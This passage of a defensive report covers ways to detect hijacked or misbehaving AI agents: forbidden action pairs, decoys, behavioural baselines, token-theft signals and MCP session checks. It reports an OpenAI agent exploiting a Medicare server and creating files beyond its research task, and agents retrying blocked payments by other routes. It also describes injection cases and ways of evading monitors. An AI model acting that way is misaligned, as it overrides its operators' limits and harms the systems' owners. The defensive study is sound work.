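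An agent's actions after a denial are probably better evidence than the number of denials. Suppose the classifier blocks the $900 payment and tells the agent that the account doesn't match the supplier's record. An agent that is working properly might ask the manager or move on to the next invoice. An agent that then sends $450 twice to the same account, or tries to change the supplier's record first, is still trying to make the blocked payment. Three denials for three unrelated suppliers more likely mean that the classifier is reacting to something about the company's invoices. As Anthropic describes it, auto mode's rule counts denials the same way in both cases, although its stated purpose is to stop an agent that keeps pursuing an outcome the user wouldn't want. A company could record the target of each denied call and suspend payments when the agent tries another way to pay the same account.

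## Forbidden requests and decoy resources

The classifiers and reruns in the previous section estimate whether an action fits the manager's request. Other signals come from rules that ordinary software can apply exactly. If the invoice agent asks to open the payroll folder and its scope doesn't include that folder, the enforcement point refuses the call, and the record shows conclusively that the agent asked for something outside its permissions.

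### Rules that software can check exactly

An agent can also ask to pass on more authority than it received. The converter, which is allowed to read one file, might hand part of its work to a third agent and request access to the whole mailbox for it. If the authorising system grants only the permissions that the request and the converter's own scope have in common, the third agent doesn't get the mailbox, but the attempt fails silently. The system therefore has to compare the access requested with the access granted and log any difference.

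A third rule detects changes to a tool's definition, which is the name, description and list of parameters that the model reads to decide how to call the tool. When the company approves a tool, the authorising system can store a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. At the start of each session, the system compares the stored hash with the current definition's hash. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the order-lookup tool's description telling the agent to mail a copy of every order to an outside address. That sentence works like any other injection, but the hashes no longer match, so the runtime can withhold the tool until somebody has compared the two versions.

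A mismatch in a tool's description is weak evidence of an attack, because correcting a spelling mistake also causes one. A match doesn't prove the tool is safe, because its operator can change what the program does without changing the description.

### Reading a contract, then writing to a stranger

Some harm comes only from a combination of steps. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent read confidential supplier contracts and send mail outside the company. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let a manipulated agent send a contract to a competitor. A service that judges each request separately would allow both steps.

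Muruaga handles this with the list X of forbidden combinations, which here contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside". The enforcement point keeps a record of the types of action the agent has taken in the session. When the agent opens a contract, the enforcement point allows the call and records it. If the agent later tries to e-mail an outside address, the enforcement point finds the earlier read and refuses. The agent can't erase the record because software outside the model holds it.

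An attacker who knows the rule could have the agent copy the contract into a shared file and then send a colleague an internal message about it. No pair on the list covers that, so Muruaga also lets rules forbid longer ordered sequences, such as read, write, send internally. The enforcement point refuses the step that would complete the sequence, even if the agent has done other work between steps.

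Muruaga proves that if the list contains at least one pair of actions needed for each outcome the company wants to prevent, no series of allowed actions can produce that outcome, because the enforcement point refuses whichever action in the pair comes second. But the list has to be complete, and the enforcement point has to process calls one at a time so that two agents working in parallel can't each get one of the two actions through.

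The rule also ignores what the e-mail contains, so an agent that has read a contract can't even tell a supplier that its invoice arrived. A pair applies in either order, so an agent that has e-mailed a supplier can't open a contract afterwards. The company can exempt a pair for a task that needs both steps, but it must do so before the session starts.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the test of the rules would not depend on whether a model obeyed an injection. This gave 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. He also ran the rules on InjecAgent, a collection of prepared attack cases that needs no live model.

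| Attack | Succeeded without the rules | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, altering records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, one directly harmful action (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

The zero results show that the mechanism works when the list suits the attacks. They don't measure how well a company would do against attacks it hadn't thought of, because Muruaga wrote a separate configuration for each benchmark setting and corrected faulty policies before the final runs. When he removed a single pair from the InjecAgent list, 39.9% of attempted data thefts succeeded.

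The rules also stopped legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of task and attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for the user's tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved such calls. In the banking setting, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% and 58.8% respectively. These figures measure lost work rather than false alarms, but they allow a rough estimate of how reliably a refusal indicates manipulation. If 8.6% of healthy sessions and every manipulated session ran into a refusal, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of about 12. If one session in 1,000 were manipulated, only about 1% of the sessions with a refusal would be manipulated ones.

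### Why the agent broke the rule

A forbidden request can show that the agent broke a rule but reveal little about why. When the invoice agent asks for the payroll folder, it may have mistyped a path, or the person who wrote its permissions may have forgotten that some invoices are stored there. The agent may also be overeager and looking for a bank detail it thinks will help, or it may be following an instruction in an invoice to fetch the salaries.

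Badly written permissions are probably common. Ibrahim and Li point out that agents come up with actions nobody listed when defining the scope, and that listing every allowed operation in advance is infeasible. Some refusals are unrelated to the request. In Muruaga's system, the enforcement point refuses every action when it can't reach its evidence store, so a network fault looks like many violations unless the log records which check failed.

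| Cause | What the agent is likely to do next | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken path | Correct the path and carry on | Whether the refused path closely resembles a permitted one |
| Badly written permission | Retry, or report that it can't finish | Whether other agents get the same refusal on the same task |
| Overeager agent | Look for another way to the same data | Whether it still asks for the folder when the invoice is removed |
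| Injected instruction | Possibly look for another way too | Whether a stranger's text mentions the folder, and whether the request disappears without that text |

As with a classifier's denial, the agent's next step is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether the agent was overeager or manipulated. To find out, the company can rerun the session several times without the invoice, in a copy of the environment where the calls have no effect. If the agent asks for the payroll folder about as often as before, the invoice probably wasn't the cause.

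An agent that makes clumsy requests may still be under an attacker's control. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which attacking agents sent all 90 of their requests for protected records to a nonexistent address because they had the version number wrong. Their logs would have looked like those of a legitimate program making mistakes.

### Harm that breaks no rule

The $900 payment to a forged account breaks none of these rules. It is within the agent's scope, it doesn't complete a forbidden combination, and the payment tool's definition is unchanged. Muruaga's rules apply to types of action and the resources involved, and he leaves checking individual parameters, such as an account number, to other software. This explains most of the 60.4% in the table, which consists of single harmful actions within the agent's scope. It also explains 14 of the 18 attacks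 that survived on AgentDojo. In those 14, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar entry.

Attackers can also split an attack across sessions. If the agent reads a contract on Monday, saves a summary, and emails the summary on Tuesday, the enforcement point's record for Tuesday contains no confidential read. Muruaga tested this attack and, as he expected, his system allowed it.

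### How a decoy works

A company can add decoy resources that have no legitimate use and monitor them, since any use of them is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with identifying the traditional kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. For agents, the company can also add fake tools.

In Ghifiardi's laboratory, a web service holding invented records had a debugging page that leaked a real access key. Ghifiardi replaced it with a fake one. An agent that opened the page found the fake key and presented it when asking for the records. The gateway in front of the service recognised the key, refused the request, and blocked all of that agent's requests for 15 minutes, even those made with a valid key. Other agents kept their access.

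To block the right agent, the gateway has to know which one presented the key. Ghifiardi identified agents by their network connection or by a signed label, and he warns that connections are unreliable when several clients share one address. The company could also plant a different fake key in each session. Then, if a key turned up on an unfamiliar computer, the company could still tell which session had leaked it.

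The decoy also has to be somewhere the agent will look. In an earlier version, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and placed decoys elsewhere, such as a fake backup file. An agent running on a small model took the real key and obtained the records after six requests without touching a decoy. Each of the two set-ups had only one session, so the result shows only that an agent can miss the decoys. More capable attackers may avoid decoys deliberately. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents could skip computers they suspected of being traps.

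### False alarms in decoy experiments

With the fake key in place of the leak, Ghifiardi ran 60 sessions on another small model, 20 in each of three conditions.

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Agent blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts, so the decoy helped only by identifying the attacking agent, which it did in 19 sessions. The test favored the decoy, because the task told the agent where to look and none of the 60 sessions included an honest agent that could have set off a false alarm.

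Four smaller trials did include one honest agent each, and three of these agents ran on language models. One of the three had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Another saw the fake key and didn't use it, and the third ran out of time. Three agents are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and these were small models, but the one false alarm shows that an honest agent can use a decoy. Ghifiardi concludes that use of a decoy is strong but not conclusive evidence and recommends a response that is easy to reverse.

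*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for its detector, which watches for calls to fake tools with names such as "admin_shell" and "internal_debug_console". The paper asserts that such a call confirms an injection with 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to those tools. The 100% figure comes from an argument about how agents ought to behave and was not measured. A user who asks an agent to test all its tools, or to find out why a program keeps crashing, could easily cause a harmless call. The detector can also fire when a text merely mentions one of the names, as an article about the detector would.

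Rassul and Rashid (2026) measured false alarms in *AgentShield*. They gave agents three fake tools, including one called "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", and five fake credentials. They also added an allowlist that limited payments to known accounts and e-mails to approved domains. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini did 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks five times each, and none of the 485 runs raised an alarm. They put the upper limit of the true false-alarm rate at 0.79%, with 95% confidence. But five runs of the same task aren't independent, and counting each task once would raise the limit to about 4%.

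Most detections came from the allowlist rather than the decoys. In 512 attacked runs on GPT-4o-mini, the allowlist fired 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. On Llama 3.3, the counts were 105 and 0. The fake credentials caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the places where the credentials were stored.

The whole system caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed. The fake tools raised only 15 alarms, so they alone can have caught at most about 12% of the 129. If their false alarm rate were as high as 0.79%, the likelihood ratio would be about 15, and with one session in 1,000 manipulated, between 1% and 2% of alarms would be real. The true share is probably much higher, since few legitimate tasks call for a tool with such a name, but showing that would take thousands of varied healthy sessions.

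Rassul and Rashid also report that agents called the fake tools 87 times although the attacker had warned them that the tools were traps. That number equals the total number of fake-tool calls across all their adaptive attacks, and some of those attacks told the agent to call a fake tool, so it's poor evidence that warnings don't work. An attacker who wants money has no reason to mention a fake tool.

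The allowlist, however, would catch the $900 payment, as long as the company keeps the list of accounts complete and the forger can't add to it. Some attacks on Llama 3.3 got past the allowlist because the model put spaces in an account number and the software didn't recognise the number.

An agent is most likely to trigger a decoy innocently when its job is to look at everything. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) cites a study in which automated scanners found storage folders with plausible names, then downloaded and read their contents. An agent asked to list a company's files or search for exposed passwords will do the same. The company can reduce these false alarms by weighing each stage of contact differently. For such an agent, listing a decoy file is almost no evidence of a problem, and opening it is little more. Trying the file's password at a bank is much harder to explain, unless the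 agent's task was to test passwords.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes the task as research into government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

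According to OpenAI's e-mail to the government, the model found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. None of the published accounts mentions an injected instruction, so this looks like an agent exceeding its scope.

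The institute could have recorded the failed attempts, but a public website blocks many visitors, and the institute could not have known what this visitor had been asked to do.

The agent never needed to log in or use a token, so Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, had no failed log-in to notice and no token to revoke. Its server could have raised an alarm when a program that produces statistical reports began listing files and creating new ones. The agent might also have opened a decoy file placed among the program files and set to raise an alarm. A decoy password would have helped only if the agent had tried to use it. One might have worked in another incident TechRadar describes, in which OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key linked to a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration data and survey statistics. The government noticed nothing in the Medicare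 case, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that its investigation would examine why.

OpenAI was in the best position to detect the problem because it had set the task and ran the agent. It could also withdraw the agent's internet access. The agent's unusual requests to one government site, after another had refused it, were a reason to look more closely. Research into public statistics doesn't require creating files on somebody else's server, so a rule against doing so would have been easy to justify. Enforcing it would have been harder because the agent sent the instructions inside requests to a public reporting page. A rule that only controlled whether the agent could send web requests would have allowed them.

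OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, using an email address for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that staff check that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone began to deal with the message. If the Medicare server had raised an alarm in June, Services Australia could have blocked the address the requests came from and fixed the vulnerability. To get the agent's authority revoked, it would also have had to work out that the agent was OpenAI's and reach someone there who could find the run and stop it.

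## Departures from an agent's past behaviour

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what an agent does in ordinary sessions. The authorising system raises an alarm when a new session departs too far from it. Unlike exact rules and decoys, this method doesn't require somebody at the company to have thought of the specific problem in advance.

### Building a baseline

Software outside the model can log the order of the invoice agent's tool calls, the resources it touches, the number and timing of its calls, and where it sends mail and money. After some weeks, the log might show that the agent looks up an order before every payment, uses one mailbox and the order database, pays about 20 invoices each working morning, and sends money to about 80 accounts. Simple statistics can describe most of this behaviour. If the daily number of payments has a standard deviation of 4, a day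 with 40 payments is five standard deviations above the average.

Each feature helps detect different failures. An agent that starts reading the whole order database at night stands out in volume and timing. The $900 payment to the forged account stands out only in its destination, as does the first payment to any new supplier.

The log should contain only sessions in which nothing went wrong, or the baseline will treat attacks as normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that quietly stop before finishing a task. The monitor learns what is normal from successful runs alone, and its threshold is set to allow false alarms on a chosen share of those runs, 10% in the main tests. But a company can't always tell which sessions went well, because a payment to a forged account looks successful until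 the supplier complains.

### Scoring a new sequence of calls

The simplest model of call order is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses such chains to study how reliably agents finish their work, and estimates their probabilities by counting. Suppose the company has logs of 1,000 healthy sessions with one invoice each.

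| Current call | Next step in the logs |
|---|---|
| Read mail (1,000) | Look up order 700, convert scan 300 |
| Convert scan (300) | Look up order 300 |
| Look up order (1,000) | Pay 900, e-mail manager 100 |
| Pay (900) | E-mail manager 900 |
| E-mail manager (1,000) | End session 1,000 |

The agent has never paid straight after converting a scan, but it still could. Smoothing, a common remedy, adds one to the count of every possible next step. There are six possible next steps (five calls and the end of the session), so the estimated probability of paying straight after a conversion is 1/306, or about 0.3%.

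Given the stationer's $640 scan, the agent follows its usual sequence: it reads, converts, looks up the order, pays, e-mails and ends. The probability of this sequence is the product of the five probabilities, 0.26. If the scan contains the hidden instruction to pay an overdue balance of $940 first, the agent reads, converts, pays, looks up the order, pays again, e-mails and ends. The probability of that sequence is about one in a million.

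Long sessions are improbable just because they have more steps, so the company averages over the n steps:

score = −(1/n) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities of the individual steps. The ordinary scan scores 0.27 and the manipulated session 2.31. All four routes in the logs score below 0.9, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag the manipulated session and none of those routes. The score for a whole session is available only after the payment has been made, but the enforcement point could also score each call when the agent proposes it and hold the $940 payment because its probability is 0.3%.

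The $900 payment to the forged account follows the usual sequence of steps, so it gets the same score as a genuine invoice. But when an honest supplier attaches three invoices to one e-mail, the agent goes back from paying to looking up an order twice. The logs contain no instance of this, so the session scores 1.79 and sets off the alarm.

A Markov chain that predicts the next call from the current one alone may be too simple. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares it with a chain based on the last two calls, with a standard criterion that penalises the extra parameters. The paper also pools its counts, which assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout a run. A company would have to test that assumption.

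### False alarms on recorded sessions

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate baseline on an agent much like the invoice agent. Their simulated assistant for a car manufacturer receives a purchase request, finds its category, budget scale and sourcing route, and submits a proposal. This process takes nine calls on average. They generated 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones.

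TraceAegis learns from normal sessions which tools come before others, then splits each session into short units that follow this order. It flags a new session if any unit breaks the order. If the order is fine, a language model checks the contents against conditions summarised from normal sessions. In a second simulation, of a clinic, one such condition was that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even if it uses the tools in a familiar order.

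With GPT-OSS-120B as its language model, TraceAegis caught 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing sessions, and 94.0% of its alarms were correct. These figures and the reported accuracy of 93.7% imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of roughly 300 normal sessions, or 6%. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22% with Gemma 3 27B.

At 6%, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 16. Many of the alarms in the test were correct because half of the sessions were abnormal. If one session in 1,000 were abnormal, only about 1.5% of alarms would be correct. By the thresholds worked out earlier, an alarm would still justify suspending an agent that could lose $5,000, but not one that could lose $200.

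The company may learn much less than this from call order alone. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors on 605 healthy and 3,797 attacked sessions. The detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as healthy sessions, so they didn't rely purely on a baseline of normal behaviour, but the comparison shows which features help detect attacks. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tasks absent from the training data, a detector given only the tool names, the length of each response and a short fingerprint of the arguments reached 0.64. When given the text of the arguments and responses instead, it reached 0.92, with false alarms on 10.7% of healthy sessions.

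Most of the attacks changed both a tool's input and its output. Of the 57 that changed only the input, for example by replacing an account number, the text-based detector found 21. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single value changes the text too little to stand out from normal variation.

### How Entra blocks risky agents

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can use this kind of detection to cut off an agent's access. It issues the tokens that agents use to reach a company's mail, files and other services. Its ID Protection feature builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and can mark the agent as risky for any of six reasons.

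| Detection | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targeted resources it doesn't usually access |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signed in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tried and failed to reach something outside its permissions |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signed in on behalf of a user already marked as risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirmed that the agent is compromised |
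| Threat intelligence | The activity matches known attack patterns |

Only the first two clearly compare the agent with its own past behaviour. A failed attempt resembles the forbidden requests discussed earlier, though it can also mean that a thief is replaying the agent's token. A confirmed compromise is an administrator's judgement and adds no evidence, but it is the most direct way to make Entra act because it sets the agent's risk level to high.

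A Microsoft policy template blocks high-risk agents from every resource that Entra protects. It starts in report-only mode and blocks nothing until an administrator switches it on. A separate policy blocks agents that have their own user accounts, as an employee would, at medium or high risk. A person with a risky account can often regain access by resetting a password, but Microsoft says blocking is the only option for an agent that uses its own identity. Every false alarm that leads to a high rating therefore stops all the agent's work through Entra, when a narrower response might have stopped only its payments.

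Microsoft lists all six detections as offline, which means that Entra calculates the risk after the sign-in rather than in real time. Entra normally applies the policy only when it next issues or refreshes a token.

The policy for agents also leaves out several common arrangements, as Microsoft explains:

- If the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, the token represents the user, so the company has to write a policy for users instead.
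- If the agent has its own user account, a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply to that account. A policy for "all users" doesn't apply to it either.
- If the agent uses an API key (a fixed password for a service), it bypasses Entra altogether. An invoice agent that pays through a bank's API key could go on paying after Entra had blocked it.

The documentation gives no false alarm or miss rate for any of the detections, so a company can't calculate their likelihood ratios. A Microsoft blog post describes agent risk as an "early stage risk evaluation". If a company leaves the policy in report-only mode for a while, it can count how many of its healthy agents the policy would have blocked, but not how many compromised ones it would have missed.

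### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the main objection to such systems in 2010, writing about network intrusion detection. A detector trained on normal traffic can report that something is new, but it has no information about whether the new thing is an attack. Ordinary traffic also varies so much that harmless novelties keep turning up, like the e-mail with three invoices. Entra allows for this by letting an administrator dismiss an alarm as a "benign true positive", meaning that the activity was unusual but did no harm.

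The objection seems even stronger for agents, because a new model, prompt or task can suddenly change their behaviour. Dubey's monitor, for example, flagged most healthy runs after a change of model. An agent that has made payments for months also departs from its past behaviour if its manager asks for a list of invoices instead, even though it is following instructions.

A detector can fail even when only the other party to the conversation changes. Naagarajan and Streif kept the agent the same in a customer-service test and replaced only the model that played the customer. The AUROC of a detector that compared the text of each run with successful runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to guessing. The AUROC of a detector that used the agent's internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810, but like the activation probes, this detector needs access to the model's internals.

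In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, then hid some of the tool names to test how the detectors handled a change of tools. Once fewer than about half of the calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so a company that had picked the best one in its own tests would have picked badly. None of these detectors did better than guessing on recorded AgentDojo runs, although one design scored 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo.

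Even on familiar data, only 7.6% of the alarms from a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks. With the same detector and attack rate, that share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were unusual enough to be hard cases. These detectors were also trained on labelled attacks, which most companies don't have.

AlignmentCheck, the judge that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, needs no history and performed better after the move. It reached 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either collection. However, Abbasi and colleagues calculated that with an open model as the judge and a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct.

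### Narrow agents and the first 30 days

The evidence partly supports reserving baselines for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs. Abbasi and colleagues found that new tasks, people and companies barely reduced their detectors' performance as long as the tools stayed the same. Zavrak saw a large drop on new tasks for the detector without access to the text, but different tasks in that collection used different tools. An invoice agent with five tools is therefore a much better candidate for a baseline than a general assistant that gets new tools every week. A narrow job doesn't eliminate false alarms, however. The purchasing agent in the TraceAegis test had a fixed routine, and about 6% of its normal sessions still set off the alarm.

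A baseline also takes time to collect. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports September 2026 advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning any detection rules.

At 20 invoices per working day, the company would have about 440 sessions after 30 days. Even if another month of testing produced no false alarms, the company couldn't show that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.7%. A month contains only one month-end and probably no annual audit, so the agent's work at the next month-end or audit may look like an attack.

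During those 30 days, as Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents run without tuned detection. If an attacker is already active, the baseline may include the attacker's activity. The gap can return whenever the company changes the agent's model or tools. A company that did so every two months and rebuilt the baseline each time would have a tuned one only half the time. It could shorten the wait by running old invoices through the new version in a copy of the environment. This would show the new order of calls, but not the normal timing or volume of live work.

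In the meantime, the company has to rely on controls that don't depend on the agent's history. The most important of these, according to Rittenhouse and Johnson, is an enforcement point that refuses every tool call the company hasn't explicitly allowed.

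## Evidence that a session or credential has been taken over

An agent whose token has been copied keeps behaving normally, so evidence of the theft has to come from the systems that issue and accept credentials. The signs they can detect depend on whether an outsider controls the agent's token, its connection to a tool or another agent, or the account the manager uses to instruct it.

### When a refresh token is used twice

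Access tokens usually expire within hours, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The authorization server also issues a refresh token, which the runtime can exchange for a new access token without the manager having to approve the agent again. The refresh token is more useful to a thief because it lets him keep obtaining access tokens.

Many servers therefore use refresh-token rotation, which makes each refresh token valid only once. Mercer (2023), in *Avoiding false positives in OAuth 2.0 refresh token theft detection*, explains how this can reveal a theft. Suppose access tokens last an hour:

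1. At 9:00, the manager approves the agent, and the server issues an access token and refresh token R1.
2. At 10:00, the access token expires. The runtime sends R1 and receives a new access token and R2. The server records that R1 is used up and that R2 descends from it.
3. At 10:05, a thief who has copied R2 sends it to the server and receives an access token and R3.
4. At 11:00, the agent's own access token expires, and its runtime sends R2. The server has already exchanged R2, so it concludes that two parties hold it.
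5. The server revokes the whole family, meaning every token that descends from the manager's approval, including the thief's R3. The manager has to approve the agent again.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) notes that the server can't tell whether the client or a thief sent the used token, so it locks out both. For public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a laptop, it requires either rotation or a token tied to a key. Other clients have to identify themselves when they refresh, so a thief would need their secret as well as the token.

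The thief in this example had 55 minutes. If he had copied the token after the agent finished work on Friday, he could have kept his access until the agent tried to refresh on Monday. If the agent had refreshed before he did, his own request would have set off the alarm and gained him nothing. A thief who steals only an access token never triggers the alarm, because he never needs to refresh. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen a token.

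Rotation also doesn't guarantee that reusing a refresh token triggers a response. According to Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*, the toolkit rotates refresh tokens by default but revokes the whole token family after a replay only if a separate setting is enabled.

### Lost replies and parallel workers

An agent can easily use a refresh token twice without an attacker being involved. Suppose the server exchanges token R1 for a new token, R2, but the network drops the reply. The runtime never receives R2, so it sends R1 again. WorkOS's *Session resilience*, a guide for developers, recommends retrying with the same token after a timeout.

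Parallel work has the same effect. *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes ten tool calls at once. If the access token has just expired, several calls may read the same refresh token from storage and try to exchange it. The first exchange succeeds, and the second looks like an attempt to use a stolen token.

This has happened with coding agents. Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* describes a bug report about Claude Code processes that started within seconds of each other and shared a token. One refreshed it, another got an error, and every session then needed a new authorization. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a code change to OpenAI's Codex, deals with a similar error by making each instance check whether another has already saved newer tokens before it refreshes its own.

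Developers can also lock the token so that only one process refreshes it at a time. Mercer considers locks error-prone because a process may crash while holding one. Mercer prefers to have the server accept the old token again for up to about 60 seconds after its first use and return the same new tokens as before.

Servers implement this grace period differently. The sample configuration in Ory's *graceful token refresh* allows three reuses within 60 seconds. Auth0's *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token* explains that Auth0 accepts only the most recently replaced token during this period, and that reusing an older one invalidates the token family.

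Mercer thinks a grace period weakens detection only slightly, because a thief would have to guess when the agent is about to refresh. That seems right for a thief who found the token in an old log file, but one with malware on the agent's machine could watch for the refresh.

A grace period also does little for unattended work. A contributor to the IETF OAuth mailing list thread *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation* points out that a background task may ignore a failed refresh and not try again for hours, and an agent that checks the mailbox twice a day could do the same.

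A second use of a refresh token is weaker evidence of theft when innocent causes are common. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a thief holds the refresh token in 1 session in 10,000, and 80% of these thefts lead to a second use. If retries and parallel calls cause a second use in 0.5% of healthy sessions, the likelihood ratio is 160, and only about 1.6% of alarms are real. If a grace period removes 95% of the innocent cases without hiding any thefts, the ratio rises to 3,200 and about 24% of alarms are real. If an interruption costs $50, revocation is justified at 1.6% for an agent that could lose $5,000, and at 24% even for one that could lose $200. A company should therefore fix its own refresh code before it relies on this alarm.

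Token reuse has two advantages over signals that come from text. A stranger can't trigger it by sending an e-mail, because that requires an old token, and no text the agent's model writes can stop the server from flagging it.

### Tokens that need a private key

Rotation detects a theft after both the thief and the agent have used the token. A sender-constrained token is useless to a thief from the start unless he also has a secret that the agent's runtime keeps. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe one way to do this in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The runtime creates a pair of keys and signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.

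When the runtime requests an access token, it includes a signed proof, and the authorization server ties the new token to the proof's public key. Each later request needs a fresh proof that covers the request's web address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one tied to the token. If a thief presents a copied token with a proof signed by his own key, the bank refuses his first payment.

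The reason for a refusal matters, because some have ordinary causes:

- **An outdated nonce.** A server may require each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that it has recently supplied. If the runtime uses an old one, the server rejects the request and sends a new nonce, and the runtime tries again. This is almost no evidence of theft.
- **The wrong time.** The clocks on the two machines may disagree. Fett and colleagues suggest allowing for small differences, or putting the server's own time in the nonce.
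- **A reused proof.** An attacker may have recorded and replayed a request, but a careless retry after a lost reply could also send the same proof twice.
- **The wrong key.** Somebody has presented the token without the private key that belongs to it. This is the strongest evidence of the four, though a worker that restarted with new keys, or two workers that share a token but not a key, could also cause it.

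A company could therefore ignore a single nonce error but replace the token if a request uses the wrong key. Replacing the token takes little effort if the runtime can get another one without involving the manager.

A valid proof is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. An attacker who can run code inside the agent's runtime can have it sign requests for him, even if the private key is in a hardware module and can't be copied. Fett and colleagues also describe a bank employee who prepares proofs with future dates on a work computer and uses them later on another machine. Requiring a nonce prevents that. The proof also doesn't cover the contents of the request, such as the amount of a payment or the account. When the invoice agent obeys a hidden instruction to pay $940, its runtime still produces a valid proof.

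Before issuing a new token, the company should find out how the old one leaked, because an agent that gave away the old token could give away the replacement too. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a test at the identity company Okta in which an agent had to fill in a form on the website of a fictional pie business. The agent ran on a small model designed without the usual safeguards. It entered its entire credential store, including passwords, an API key and an access token, in the e-mail address field, although nobody had asked for them.

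### Hijacked tool connections

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server may give the agent a session ID, which the runtime sends with later requests to link them to the same exchange. If the server also accepts the ID as proof of identity, anyone who obtains it can make requests as the agent. MCP's security guidance forbids this and recommends tying each session ID to a particular user.

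A server that follows the guidance can detect when a request in a session the company opened arrives with somebody else's token. The only likely innocent explanation is a programming error that mixes up two users. The server should refuse the request and end the session. A session ID that appears at a second network address is much weaker evidence of a takeover, because laptops change networks and cloud programs often send requests through several addresses.

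An attacker can also use a stolen session ID to send messages to the agent. Large services often run several servers that share a message queue. The attacker sends a message with that ID to one server, which adds it to the queue, and another server delivers it to the agent as though it came from the tool. The runtime can check whether each reply matches a request it sent, but this check doesn't cover unrequested notices, which MCP servers may legitimately send, for example when their list of tools changes. After a tool-change notice, the runtime can compare hashes of the new tool definitions with the stored ones.

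### Instructions smuggled between agents

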